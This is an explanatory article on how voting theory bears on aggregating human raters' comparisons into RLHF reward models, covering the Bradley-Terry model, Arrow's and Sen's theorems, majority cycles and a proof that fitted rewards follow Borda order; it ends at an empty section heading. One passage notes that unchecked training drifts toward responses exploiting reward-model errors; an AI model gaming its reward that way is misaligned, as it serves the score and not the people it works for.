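# Voting theory and the aggregation of rater preferences in reward models

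## How rater comparisons become a single reward

Voting theory, or social choice theory, is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one collective decision. Its classical subjects are elections and committees, but it also bears on training AI chatbots from human judgments. Many people judge a chatbot's answers and they often disagree, yet the developer needs one standard to train against.

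The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters judge AI responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their judgments. The reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses with high numbers. The trained system is called the policy, which means the AI viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

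Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs, including tasks such as a backflip for which it was unclear how to write a scoring formula. ChatGPT later made RLHF famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, which also includes a newer method that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify, on which reasonable people differ.

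### From picks to scores

Raters usually compare responses rather than grade them. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give comparisons more easily than absolute scores in some domains, and Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The basic data point therefore consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response one rater preferred. It mostly leaves out how strong the preference was. In some early projects, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced it to a binary choice before fitting the reward model.

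*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human rankings to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields up to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI pooled all the contractors' comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, and fitted the reward model with a formula that has no term for who made each comparison.

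To get from picks to scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater picks A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between rewards.

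Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded picks as likely as possible. Each pick has a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the developer adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over the whole pool small. If the reward model puts A two points above B, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.13 and a rater who picks B adds 2.13. Now suppose many raters judge this one pair and 60% of them pick A. The average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.6, which happens at a gap of about 0.41. The gap ends up as a record of how the raters split. (If every rater picks A, no finite gap is best, since a wider one always lowers the loss a little more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists.)

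With three or more responses, the rewards have to fit several pairs at once. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the odds multiply. If 60% of raters pick A over B and 60% pick B over C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair, and the Bradley-Terry model then requires odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. Actual raters may split differently, in which case no set of rewards reproduces all the splits and the fit is a compromise. Under idealised conditions, that compromise ranks responses exactly by Borda score, a measure from an eighteenth-century voting rule, as a later section proves.

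In practice, the reward model is a neural network that computes the reward for every response, so the rewards can't be set independently. It is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, and it has to score responses that no rater saw. Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe this as one of the core differences from an election in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. Election candidates form a fixed list, and theorists commonly assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each rater sees only a few of them, and few raters see any one response.

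### From scores to a trained policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer no longer needs a rater for every response and can train the policy against the scores. Maximising the score alone works badly, though. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those the raters judged, and unchecked training tends to drift toward responses that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is usually the same language model after training on human-written example answers. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

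average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the old policy's. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

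π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives response y, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. In words, the ideal policy is the starting policy times the exponential of the scaled reward. (Some works use β for the inverse of this quantity, among them Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, so in their formulas a large β means a weak penalty.)

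Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often in the earlier example, where raters split 60 to 40. With β = 1, the ideal policy produces A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.1, it produces A 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that under a weak penalty even a small reward gap can shift a lot of probability, so an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

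Real training only approximates this ideal, because the policy is a neural network that the developer adjusts in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization, which solves the formula above for r and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The developer can then fit the policy to the picks without a separate reward model, under the same assumption about raters.

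### Disagreement as noise, and hidden context

The Bradley-Terry model has one reward function and attributes every departure from it to chance, so it treats disagreement between raters as measurement error. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard model implies all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is far better. A common refinement multiplies the reward gap between the options by a reliability score for each rater, so that careful raters follow the gap closely and careless ones barely do. This version still has only one reward function, so it can't easily represent a careful rater who wants something else.

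Disagreement is common even among selected raters. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT contractors and gave them detailed instructions, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for such a complex task. The figure alone doesn't show whether the other 27% came from mistakes or from different standards.

Whether developers may treat disagreement as noise depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to more cases than the developer can review, in which case disagreement is error and it makes sense to remove it. They may instead supply evidence. A majority verdict can be defensible when the evidence concerns an objective fact, but if the question is what a community finds offensive, the spread of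 opinion is what developers should measure. Or raters may have authority, as a representative sample of the public with a right to a say, in which case the developer owes them a fair way of settling the dispute.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that only some of the raters' picks express a stable preference. Others express a weak preference that the act of asking helped to form, or no preference at all. Some of the disagreement between raters is therefore probably noise, but the pooled picks do not show how much.

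Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, and the day of the week could be another if it affects what people prefer. The rater's instructions could also be hidden context. One Anthropic dataset combines choices of the more helpful response with choices of the less harmful one, and a reward model fitted to the whole dataset receives no label for which criterion the rater was asked to use. Ordinary error also fits the definition if it is treated as the effect of a passing state of mind.

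In their hypothetical opening example, a company uses customer feedback to train an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions. One of the questions it asks customers is whether they prefer to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. This leaves most users slightly better off, but low-income students, who relied on that information to see how they could afford college, are much worse off.

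Suppose 80% of customers are high-income students and 20% are low-income students. Including the grant information benefits each low-income student by 10 and harms each high-income student by 1 in wasted attention, so the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the picks record only which response each student prefers, not by how much. They run 80 to 20 against the grant, so the fitted reward for the response that mentions it is 1.39 lower than the reward for the other response.

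Pooled comparisons don't distinguish disagreement among raters from random error. If 80% of raters always choose one response and 20% always choose the other, the totals are the same as if all raters preferred the first response but chose the second by mistake a fifth of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits both cases equally well. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know which rater made each choice, over repeated questions.

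### The same picks as votes

If raters really disagree, fitting a reward model resolves their disagreement in some way, and voting theory has terms for describing how. The pairwise share of A over B is the fraction of raters who prefer A to B. A Condorcet winner is a response that would win a head-to-head majority vote against every other response.

There may be no response that a majority of raters prefers to every other. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each rater is consistent. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the subject of the next section, shows that the problem extends well beyond majority voting.

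The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it wins against each response that raters compare it with, averaged over those responses. Accounts of elections usually count points instead. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a version in which each voter gives m − 1 points to the first of m options, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. When every rater ranks every response and each comparison counts equally, points and average shares produce the same order, because a response earns one point each time a rater places it above another.

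The sections that follow reuse one small example. Five raters judge three answers to the same question, called Short, Medium and Long. Three raters rank them Short, Medium, Long, and the other two rank them Medium, Long, Short. Short therefore beats both Medium and Long by 3 to 2, and Medium beats Long by 5 to 0. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place, so Medium scores 7, Short 6 and Long 2.

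| Answer | Share over Short | Share over Medium | Share over Long | Borda score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Medium | 2/5 | – | 5/5 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Long | 2/5 | 0/5 | – | 0.2 | 2 |

Short is the Condorcet winner, and Medium has the highest Borda score.

Proofs can establish which answer a given rule favours in a case like this, but only under assumptions that real training partly meets, such as unlimited comparisons. Experiments on models and recorded preferences test how far these results hold in practice. Only the records of deployed systems show what developers do. The evidence below follows that order.

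## Arrow's theorem and what it implies for a single reward

Kenneth Arrow proved the theorem while a graduate student in economics and published it in 1951. Earlier theorists such as Borda and Condorcet had mostly studied particular voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed properties that any reasonable method might need and proved that no method has all of them when there are three or more options.

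### The conditions

The setting is a fixed list of options and a fixed, finite group of voters, each of whom ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. A method takes these rankings and returns a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in what is now their standard form:

- The method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
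- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It is therefore transitive: if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B (unanimity).
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference the collective ranking follows, whatever the others want.

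Arrow's theorem is that with at least three options and at least two voters, no method meets all five conditions.

For any four of Arrow's five conditions, some method meets all four. Pairwise majority voting fails only because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. A ranking fixed in advance fails only unanimity, and the Borda count fails only independence. Majority voting also works if the voters' preferences are suitably restricted, for instance to single-peaked ones, which a later section covers.

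Independence is the least obvious condition because it involves comparing two situations. Suppose some voters change where they rank C, but each voter's order of A and B stays the same. Independence then requires the collective order of A and B to stay the same too.

### A proof in four steps

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shortens the argument by identifying a voter who can move an option from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top by changing their own ballot. The proof then shows that if a method meets the first four conditions, this voter is a dictator.

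1. Pick an option B, and suppose every voter ranks B either first or last, in any mixture. Then the collective ranking must also put B first or last. If it didn't, some option A would rank at least as high as B, and some other option C no higher than B. Now let every voter move C above A. Because B sits at one end of every ballot, nobody has to change their order of A and B, or of B and C. By independence, A is still at least level with B, and B with C, so by transitivity A is at least level with C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so unanimity puts C above A, which is a contradiction.

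2. Start with every voter ranking B last, so that by unanimity B is last collectively. Go through the voters one at a time, moving B from last place to first. At the end B is first collectively. By step 1 it can never sit in the middle, so it must jump from bottom to top when one particular voter moves it. Call this person the pivotal voter.

3. The pivotal voter decides the order of every pair that leaves out B. Take two other options, A and C, and suppose the pivotal voter prefers A to C. Let the pivotal voter place B between them, while the voters who moved earlier put B first and the later ones put B last. This changes nobody's order of A and C. Everyone now orders A and B as they did just before the jump, when B was at the bottom, so A ranks above B. Everyone orders B and C as they did just after the jump, when B was at the top, so B ranks above C. By transitivity A ranks above C, whatever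 the other voters think of those two.

4. Repeating the argument with C in B's place produces a voter who decides the order of A and B. This must be the same person, because in step 2 the pivotal voter's move alone reversed the collective order of A and B. The same reasoning covers every other pair that includes B, so the pivotal voter is a dictator.

The proof relies mainly on independence, which keeps the collective order of some pair fixed while the proof repeatedly rearranges other parts of the ballots.

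### What a fitted reward gives up

Suppose every rater judges every pair equally often. A fitted reward model then always produces a transitive ranking, because it gives each response a number. It can handle any combination of picks, given a small penalty on large rewards, and it gives every rater the same weight. By Arrow's theorem it must therefore violate either unanimity or independence, and in this setting it violates independence. (A reward model with a restricted form can violate unanimity as well, as a later section shows.)

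In the five-rater example, three raters rank the answers Short, Medium, Long, and two rank them Medium, Long, Short. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all three pairs puts Medium's reward 0.31 above Short's and Long's 1.24 below Short's. Medium gets the highest reward even though three of the five raters prefer Short to it. If the developer leaves Long out of the comparisons, the fit depends only on the 3 to 2 split between Short and Medium, and it puts Short 0.41 above Medium.

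Arrow's condition is strictly about changed rankings rather than removed options, but the example violates it too. If Long stays in and the two raters who ranked it second move it to last, their ranking becomes Medium, Short, Long. No rater has changed their order of Short and Medium, yet the collective order of those two flips.

| Situation | Raters preferring Short to Medium | Borda points, Short | Borda points, Medium | Fitted rewards |
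|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers, original rankings | 3 of 5 | 6 | 7 | Medium ahead by 0.31 |
| Long removed | 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | Short ahead by 0.41 |
| Long kept, but every rater ranks it last | 3 of 5 | 8 | 7 | Short ahead by about 0.41 |

(In the last row Long never wins a comparison, so without a penalty its reward sinks indefinitely and the gap between the other two approaches 0.41.)

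This may not be a defect. The economist Ian Little objected to Arrow's framework in 1952 on roughly this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Little accepted that new tastes could bring a new collective ordering but saw no reason why it should resemble the old one. There is also a case for letting Long affect the result, since two raters placed it between Medium and Short, which might suggest that they dislike Short quite a lot. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that independence is unjustifiably strong and proposes a weaker condition, which a later section compares with the Borda count.

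Violating independence of irrelevant alternatives is a practical problem for reward models because the developer decides which responses raters compare, often by sampling them from a model. A different batch of responses can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers even if no rater changes their mind about either.

### Mishra's argument against universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers use RLHF to align AI systems through a democratic process. Mishra's broader claim, that RLHF cannot align an AI system with everyone, rests on a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

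Sen proved that no method of collective choice can satisfy two conditions for every combination of preferences. The first is that at least two people each have a pair of options that is their own business, such as two colours for their own walls, and the group must respect their preference on that pair. The second is that the group never picks an option if everyone prefers some other one. Sen's theorem does not require independence or a transitive collective ranking.

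The textbook chapter *Aggregation* retells Sen's example, in which Prude and Lewd have one copy of a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody read it. Prude gets to decide between reading it and nobody reading it, and prefers nobody, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd gets to decide between reading it and nobody reading it, and prefers to read it, which rules out nobody reading it. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which rules out the only remaining option, Lewd reading it.

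Mishra adapts this to two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". This example doesn't produce the contradiction, because the collective ranking "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist" respects both of the choices that Mishra treats as protected and the raters' only shared preference, "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's theorem still holds, since it doesn't depend on this example.

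A more serious problem arises in applying the theorems to actual systems. Both theorems concern methods that must handle every possible combination of preferences. They prove that any such method fails for some combination, but not that a particular group of raters has those preferences. Mishra concludes that any AI agent built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. That may well be true, but showing it would take evidence about users' preferences. The conclusion from Arrow's theorem also needs qualifying, because many methods, including the Borda count, treat all raters equally. Arrow proved that each of them breaks some other condition.

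The first of Mishra's two policy recommendations is that developers disclose the voting rule they use, for instance in a model card, the short public document that describes an AI model. Two companies whose raters have identical preferences could still build different systems because they aggregate those preferences differently, and without disclosure an outside auditor could not tell why. Mishra thinks it would be even better if all developers agreed on one rule, although it isn't obvious how they would choose it.

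This recommendation is sound even without an impossibility theorem, since it only requires that reasonable rules disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each pick a different winner. A company that reports only who its raters were therefore leaves out the aggregation rule, which can determine the result.

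Mishra also recommends building models for particular groups or tasks instead of one model for everybody. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and proposes adapting to each user, within safety limits that apply to all. Separate models would deal with much ordinary disagreement, such as whether an explanation should be short or detailed. They wouldn't remove Sen's problem, because it comes from people's preferences about what others get. *Aggregation* calls these "nosy" preferences, and some are reasonable, like not wanting strangers to receive instructions for building a bomb. Conitzer and colleagues add that some institutions, such as a national government, may need a single system for everyone.

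### How much of the theorem carries over to training

Dai and Fleisig warn against naively reading Arrow's theorem to mean that any system relying on direct public input is untenable. They restate the classical conditions for reward models because RLHF differs from elections in the ways described earlier. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than a set margin, the reward model must score the preferred response higher by more than that margin, even if no rater ever saw either response. Some conditions, such as the requirement that an option ranked first by a majority should win, have no clear counterpart because the aim is no longer to pick one winner.

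However, none of these mismatches is enough on its own to escape the theorem. A method that scores infinitely many responses also ranks any three of them. Sampling provides less information about preferences than Arrow assumed, which can hardly make the task easier. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) studies methods that use only a finite sample of people and issues. It also derives impossibility results, along with more encouraging results about how well such methods generalise.

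The most promising mismatch with Arrow's setting is the assumption that preferences have structure. Dai and Fleisig describe each response by its features and each rater by the weight they give each feature. Under that model some combinations of rankings can't occur, so Arrow's first condition no longer applies in full. This doesn't guarantee a way around the theorem, because two features are enough for a majority cycle if some raters count a feature as a merit and others as a fault.

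Later authors have mostly read the theorem cautiously. Gârbacea accepts that its formal conditions don't carry over directly, because Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options and RLHF fits a continuous reward function, but maintains that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) calls impossibility results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. That seems right for deployed systems as a whole, but it is too cautious for a small set of responses that every rater has compared. In that case, the theorem applies as it stands, because the fitted rewards imply a ranking and the raters supplied only choices between responses.

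Conitzer and colleagues take the theorem as a starting point for design. They summarize the literature as showing that a method based on rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and people with vetoes. Which other conditions matter depends on the decision. An online poll needs protection against people voting twice under different names, but a show of hands among colleagues doesn't. Even equal weight for every rater is debatable, since a developer might have good reason to give experienced raters more say. This fits Arrow's view of the conditions as value judgments that are not always desirable together.

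Another reply is that training has to produce a policy, not a full ranking. This wouldn't help much if the policy had to pick one best response, because Conitzer and colleagues point to a similar theorem for methods that choose a single winner. But a policy is a probability distribution over responses. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, no strict ranking agrees with all three majorities, but a policy that produces each response a third of the time treats them evenly. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the group could choose between such distributions, and note that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may itself be unfair. Standard RLHF doesn't take full advantage of this because it learns a reward first. A later section examines methods that do.

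### Strength of preference as a way out

Arrow's voters submit only rankings because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility (how much an outcome is worth to them) to another's. Sen later extended the framework to methods that take utilities as input. Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person's utility is measured on a separate scale. But if one unit of utility means the same for everybody, ranking options by total utility satisfies counterparts of all of Arrow's conditions. It satisfies independence because the totals for Short and Medium don't depend on what anyone thinks of Long.

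The economist John Harsanyi gave a separate argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between risky prospects, as expected utility theory requires, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so somebody still has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's.

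Pairwise picks don't contain this information. In the Pell Grant example they would still have run 80 to 20 if each low-income student had gained 1 instead of 10, although the average effect of mentioning the grant would then have been negative. (Picks might reveal something about strength if raters waver more between answers they value almost equally. A later section works out how much that can secure.)

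To avoid Arrow's result this way, a developer therefore has to collect more than picks, or assume more about them. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict how each kind of rater would rate a response, then combining the predictions with an explicit formula. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) covers the case where each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. Its methods maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and its tests include human preferences over kidney allocation and language model responses. Both approaches depend on a common scale. If one rater's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's 5, adding the ratings brings back the problem Arrow identified.

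### When a reward can match every majority

Arrow's theorem concerns methods for combining preferences, not whether a reward can agree with every majority in a given set of raters. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. A reward agrees with every majority if, whenever more than half of the raters prefer one response to another, it gives the preferred response the higher number.

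If a single reward agrees with every pairwise comparison, the comparisons can't contain a cycle, because a response in the cycle would need a higher reward than itself. Conversely, if there is no cycle, some response beats all the others. We give that response the highest reward, then repeat the process with the remaining responses, assigning a lower reward each time.

Training may not find such a reward even when one exists. The five-rater example has no cycle, so a suitable reward exists, but the Bradley-Terry fit still puts Medium above Short. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern of five rankings to show that fully optimised RLHF can converge to a response other than the Condorcet winner.

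How often should we expect cycles? With three responses they are fairly uncommon. When Liu and colleagues drew the proportions of raters holding each of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. With many responses the picture changes completely. Suppose there are at least three raters and each independently picks a ranking of n responses, with every ranking equally likely. Then the chance of at least one cycle is at least

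1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

If three raters rank responses at random, their majority preferences over any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If the responses are split into separate groups of three, each group has an independent 1/18 chance of a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 16% with 9 responses, 44% with 30, and 99.7% with 300.

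With three responses and all rankings equally likely, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of raters grows.

It is unrealistic to assume that all rankings are equally likely, since this implies that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. A rater picks the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches one exponentially fast.

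Under the Luce model, a single reward can still represent the whole population of raters perfectly, even when the majority preferences of a fixed panel form cycles. Every rater draws from the same weights, so they disagree only by chance. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of each weight as its reward. The cycles appear because a fixed panel is too small to identify the preferred response in every one of a vast number of close comparisons. If the weights all differ and the list of responses stays fixed, adding raters makes the cycles disappear.

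The chance of a cycle therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution of rankings. If an odd number of raters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the chance is zero for any number of responses. By contrast, Liu and colleagues show that if more than half of the raters follow the Luce model, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists still tends to zero, whatever rankings the other raters have. There must be a cycle whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

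A cycle may also do little harm. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so the best choice is clear. Under the Luce model, Condorcet winners become rare much more slowly than cycles become common. With three raters, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They also acknowledge that raters typically rank only a few responses and that developers stop training well before the policy reaches its theoretical optimum. Whether actual raters' majority preferences form cycles is an empirical question, which a later section addresses with recorded data.

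## The proof that reward learning ranks responses by Borda score

Arrow's theorem shows that any method for combining rankings must violate at least one desirable condition, but it doesn't identify which method a developer is using. A more specific theorem shows that, under idealised conditions, the rewards from a Bradley-Terry fit put responses in the same order as their Borda scores. The proof needs only a few lines of calculus.

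### The theorem and its proof

Fix one prompt and a finite list of possible responses. To collect a comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from the same distribution, in which response A has probability D(A), and asks a randomly chosen rater to pick one. Write P(A, B) for the pairwise share of A over B. With unlimited comparisons, the average loss is

L(r) = − Σ D(A) × D(B) × P(A, B) × log σ(r(A) − r(B)),

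where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses. The Borda score of A is the chance that a random rater prefers A to a response drawn at random from the same distribution:

Borda(A) = Σ D(B) × P(A, B).

This sum includes A itself and treats that comparison as a tie, so P(A, A) is 1/2. (The scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in the five-rater example leave out self-comparisons. When all responses are equally likely, including them rescales every score in the same way and can't change the order.)

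In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, if finite rewards minimise L, then r(A) > r(B) exactly when Borda(A) > Borda(B).

1. Take a single pair, A and B, and write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Apart from the sampling weights, the pair contributes −P(A, B) log σ(d) − P(B, A) log σ(−d) to the loss. Raising r(A) slightly changes this at the rate −P(A, B)(1 − σ(d)) + P(B, A)σ(d). The two shares add up to one, so the expression simplifies to σ(d) − P(A, B). This is the share the model predicts for A minus the share A really gets.

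2. Add up these differences over every B, with the sampling weights. The derivative of L with respect to r(A) is D(A) × Σ D(B) × [σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A, B)]. At the minimum it must be zero for every response.

3. Divide by D(A) and rearrange:

   Borda(A) = Σ D(B) × σ(r(A) − r(B)).

   The best fit therefore reproduces each response's average share exactly, although it may get the individual shares wrong.

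4. Let f(t) = Σ D(B) × σ(t − r(B)). This is the average share the model would predict for a response with reward t. Every term rises with t, so f is strictly increasing. By step 3, Borda(A) = f(r(A)), and f is the same function for every response. A higher reward therefore always goes with a higher Borda score, and the reverse.

Step 4 depends on including self-comparisons, because without them each response would have a slightly different f. Step 1 depends on the logistic function. With most other S-shaped curves, each difference between predicted and actual share would be multiplied by its own weight, and the sum would no longer be a Borda score.

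The theorem assumes that a finite best fit exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues penalize large rewards, which guarantees that one does. If all responses are equally likely, the penalty only adds a multiple of t to f. The sum is still increasing, so the reward order still matches the Borda order.

### Checking the five-rater example

With Short's reward set at 0, the fitted rewards are about +0.31 for Medium and −1.24 for Long. The table compares the shares these rewards predict with the raters' actual shares.

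| Answer | Predicted shares | Predicted average | Actual shares | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.42 over Medium, 0.78 over Long | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.58 over Short, 0.82 over Long | 0.70 | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.22 over Short, 0.18 over Medium | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.20 |

All three averages match, as step 3 requires, and the rewards follow the Borda order of Medium, Short, Long. But the fit understates Short's share over Medium, Medium's over Long and Long's over Short, each by the same amount, about 0.18. Each answer's share is therefore too low against one rival and too high against the other, and the errors cancel in its average. For Short against Medium, the error is large enough that the fit predicts the wrong majority. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact shares.

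Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues use the same pattern of rankings in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), where five people choose a favourite colour. They find it counterintuitive that the winning colour is the second choice of three of the five.

When the policy is then trained on this reward, Halpern and colleagues point out, a response's Borda score determines how much its probability grows relative to the other responses, not its final probability. Suppose the starting policy produces Short 60% of the time, Medium 30% and Long 10%. With β = 1, the ideal policy produces them 58%, 39% and 3% of the time. Medium gains the most, but Short is still the most common answer. With β = 0.1, Medium's share rises to about 91%.

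### Where the result comes from

The equation in step 3 is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model generated the results. Under that assumption the theorem is unsurprising, because a response with a higher true reward wins more often on average.

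The theorem above doesn't need this assumption. It holds for any set of shares, including those that no rewards can reproduce. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated it in nearly this form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009). Rajkumar and Agarwal also explored the link between fitted rewards and Borda scores in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), which studied when ranking algorithms converge to an optimal ranking.

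Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF in 2023 and worked out how the Borda order differs from the order of average utility. Their main addition was hidden context, which allows the shares to come from raters with fixed, consistent preferences. Earlier authors had used the equation to estimate the strength of players or teams. With hidden context, the theorem describes how training resolves disagreement between raters.

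### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes unlimited data, so that the shares are exact. The same algebra applies to the observed shares in a finite dataset if raters compare every pair equally often, but real datasets are much sparser than that.

The proof also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently of the others, which a neural network can't do. A later section shows that this limitation can make a reward model contradict even unanimous raters.

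The third assumption is that every response faces opponents from the same fixed distribution. The result fails without it. Suppose raters prefer A to a strong response S 60% of the time, B to a weak response W 70% of the time, and S to W 90% of the time, and the dataset contains no other pairs. B has the higher average share, 0.7 against 0.6. But the Bradley-Terry model can match all three shares exactly, and it then gives A a reward 1.76 higher than B's because A faced a much stronger opponent. Chess ratings adjust for opponents' strength in the same way. So if a developer chooses pairs unevenly, the fitted order can differ from the order by average share of wins.

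Finally, the Borda result requires fitting the model to the raters' individual picks. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems instead reduce each pair to a majority label before fitting, which discards the size of the majority. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the five-rater example, that would put Short first.

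Because of these conditions, the theorem describes the optimum of the Bradley-Terry objective. How close a particular reward model comes to that optimum is an empirical question.

### Borda score and average utility

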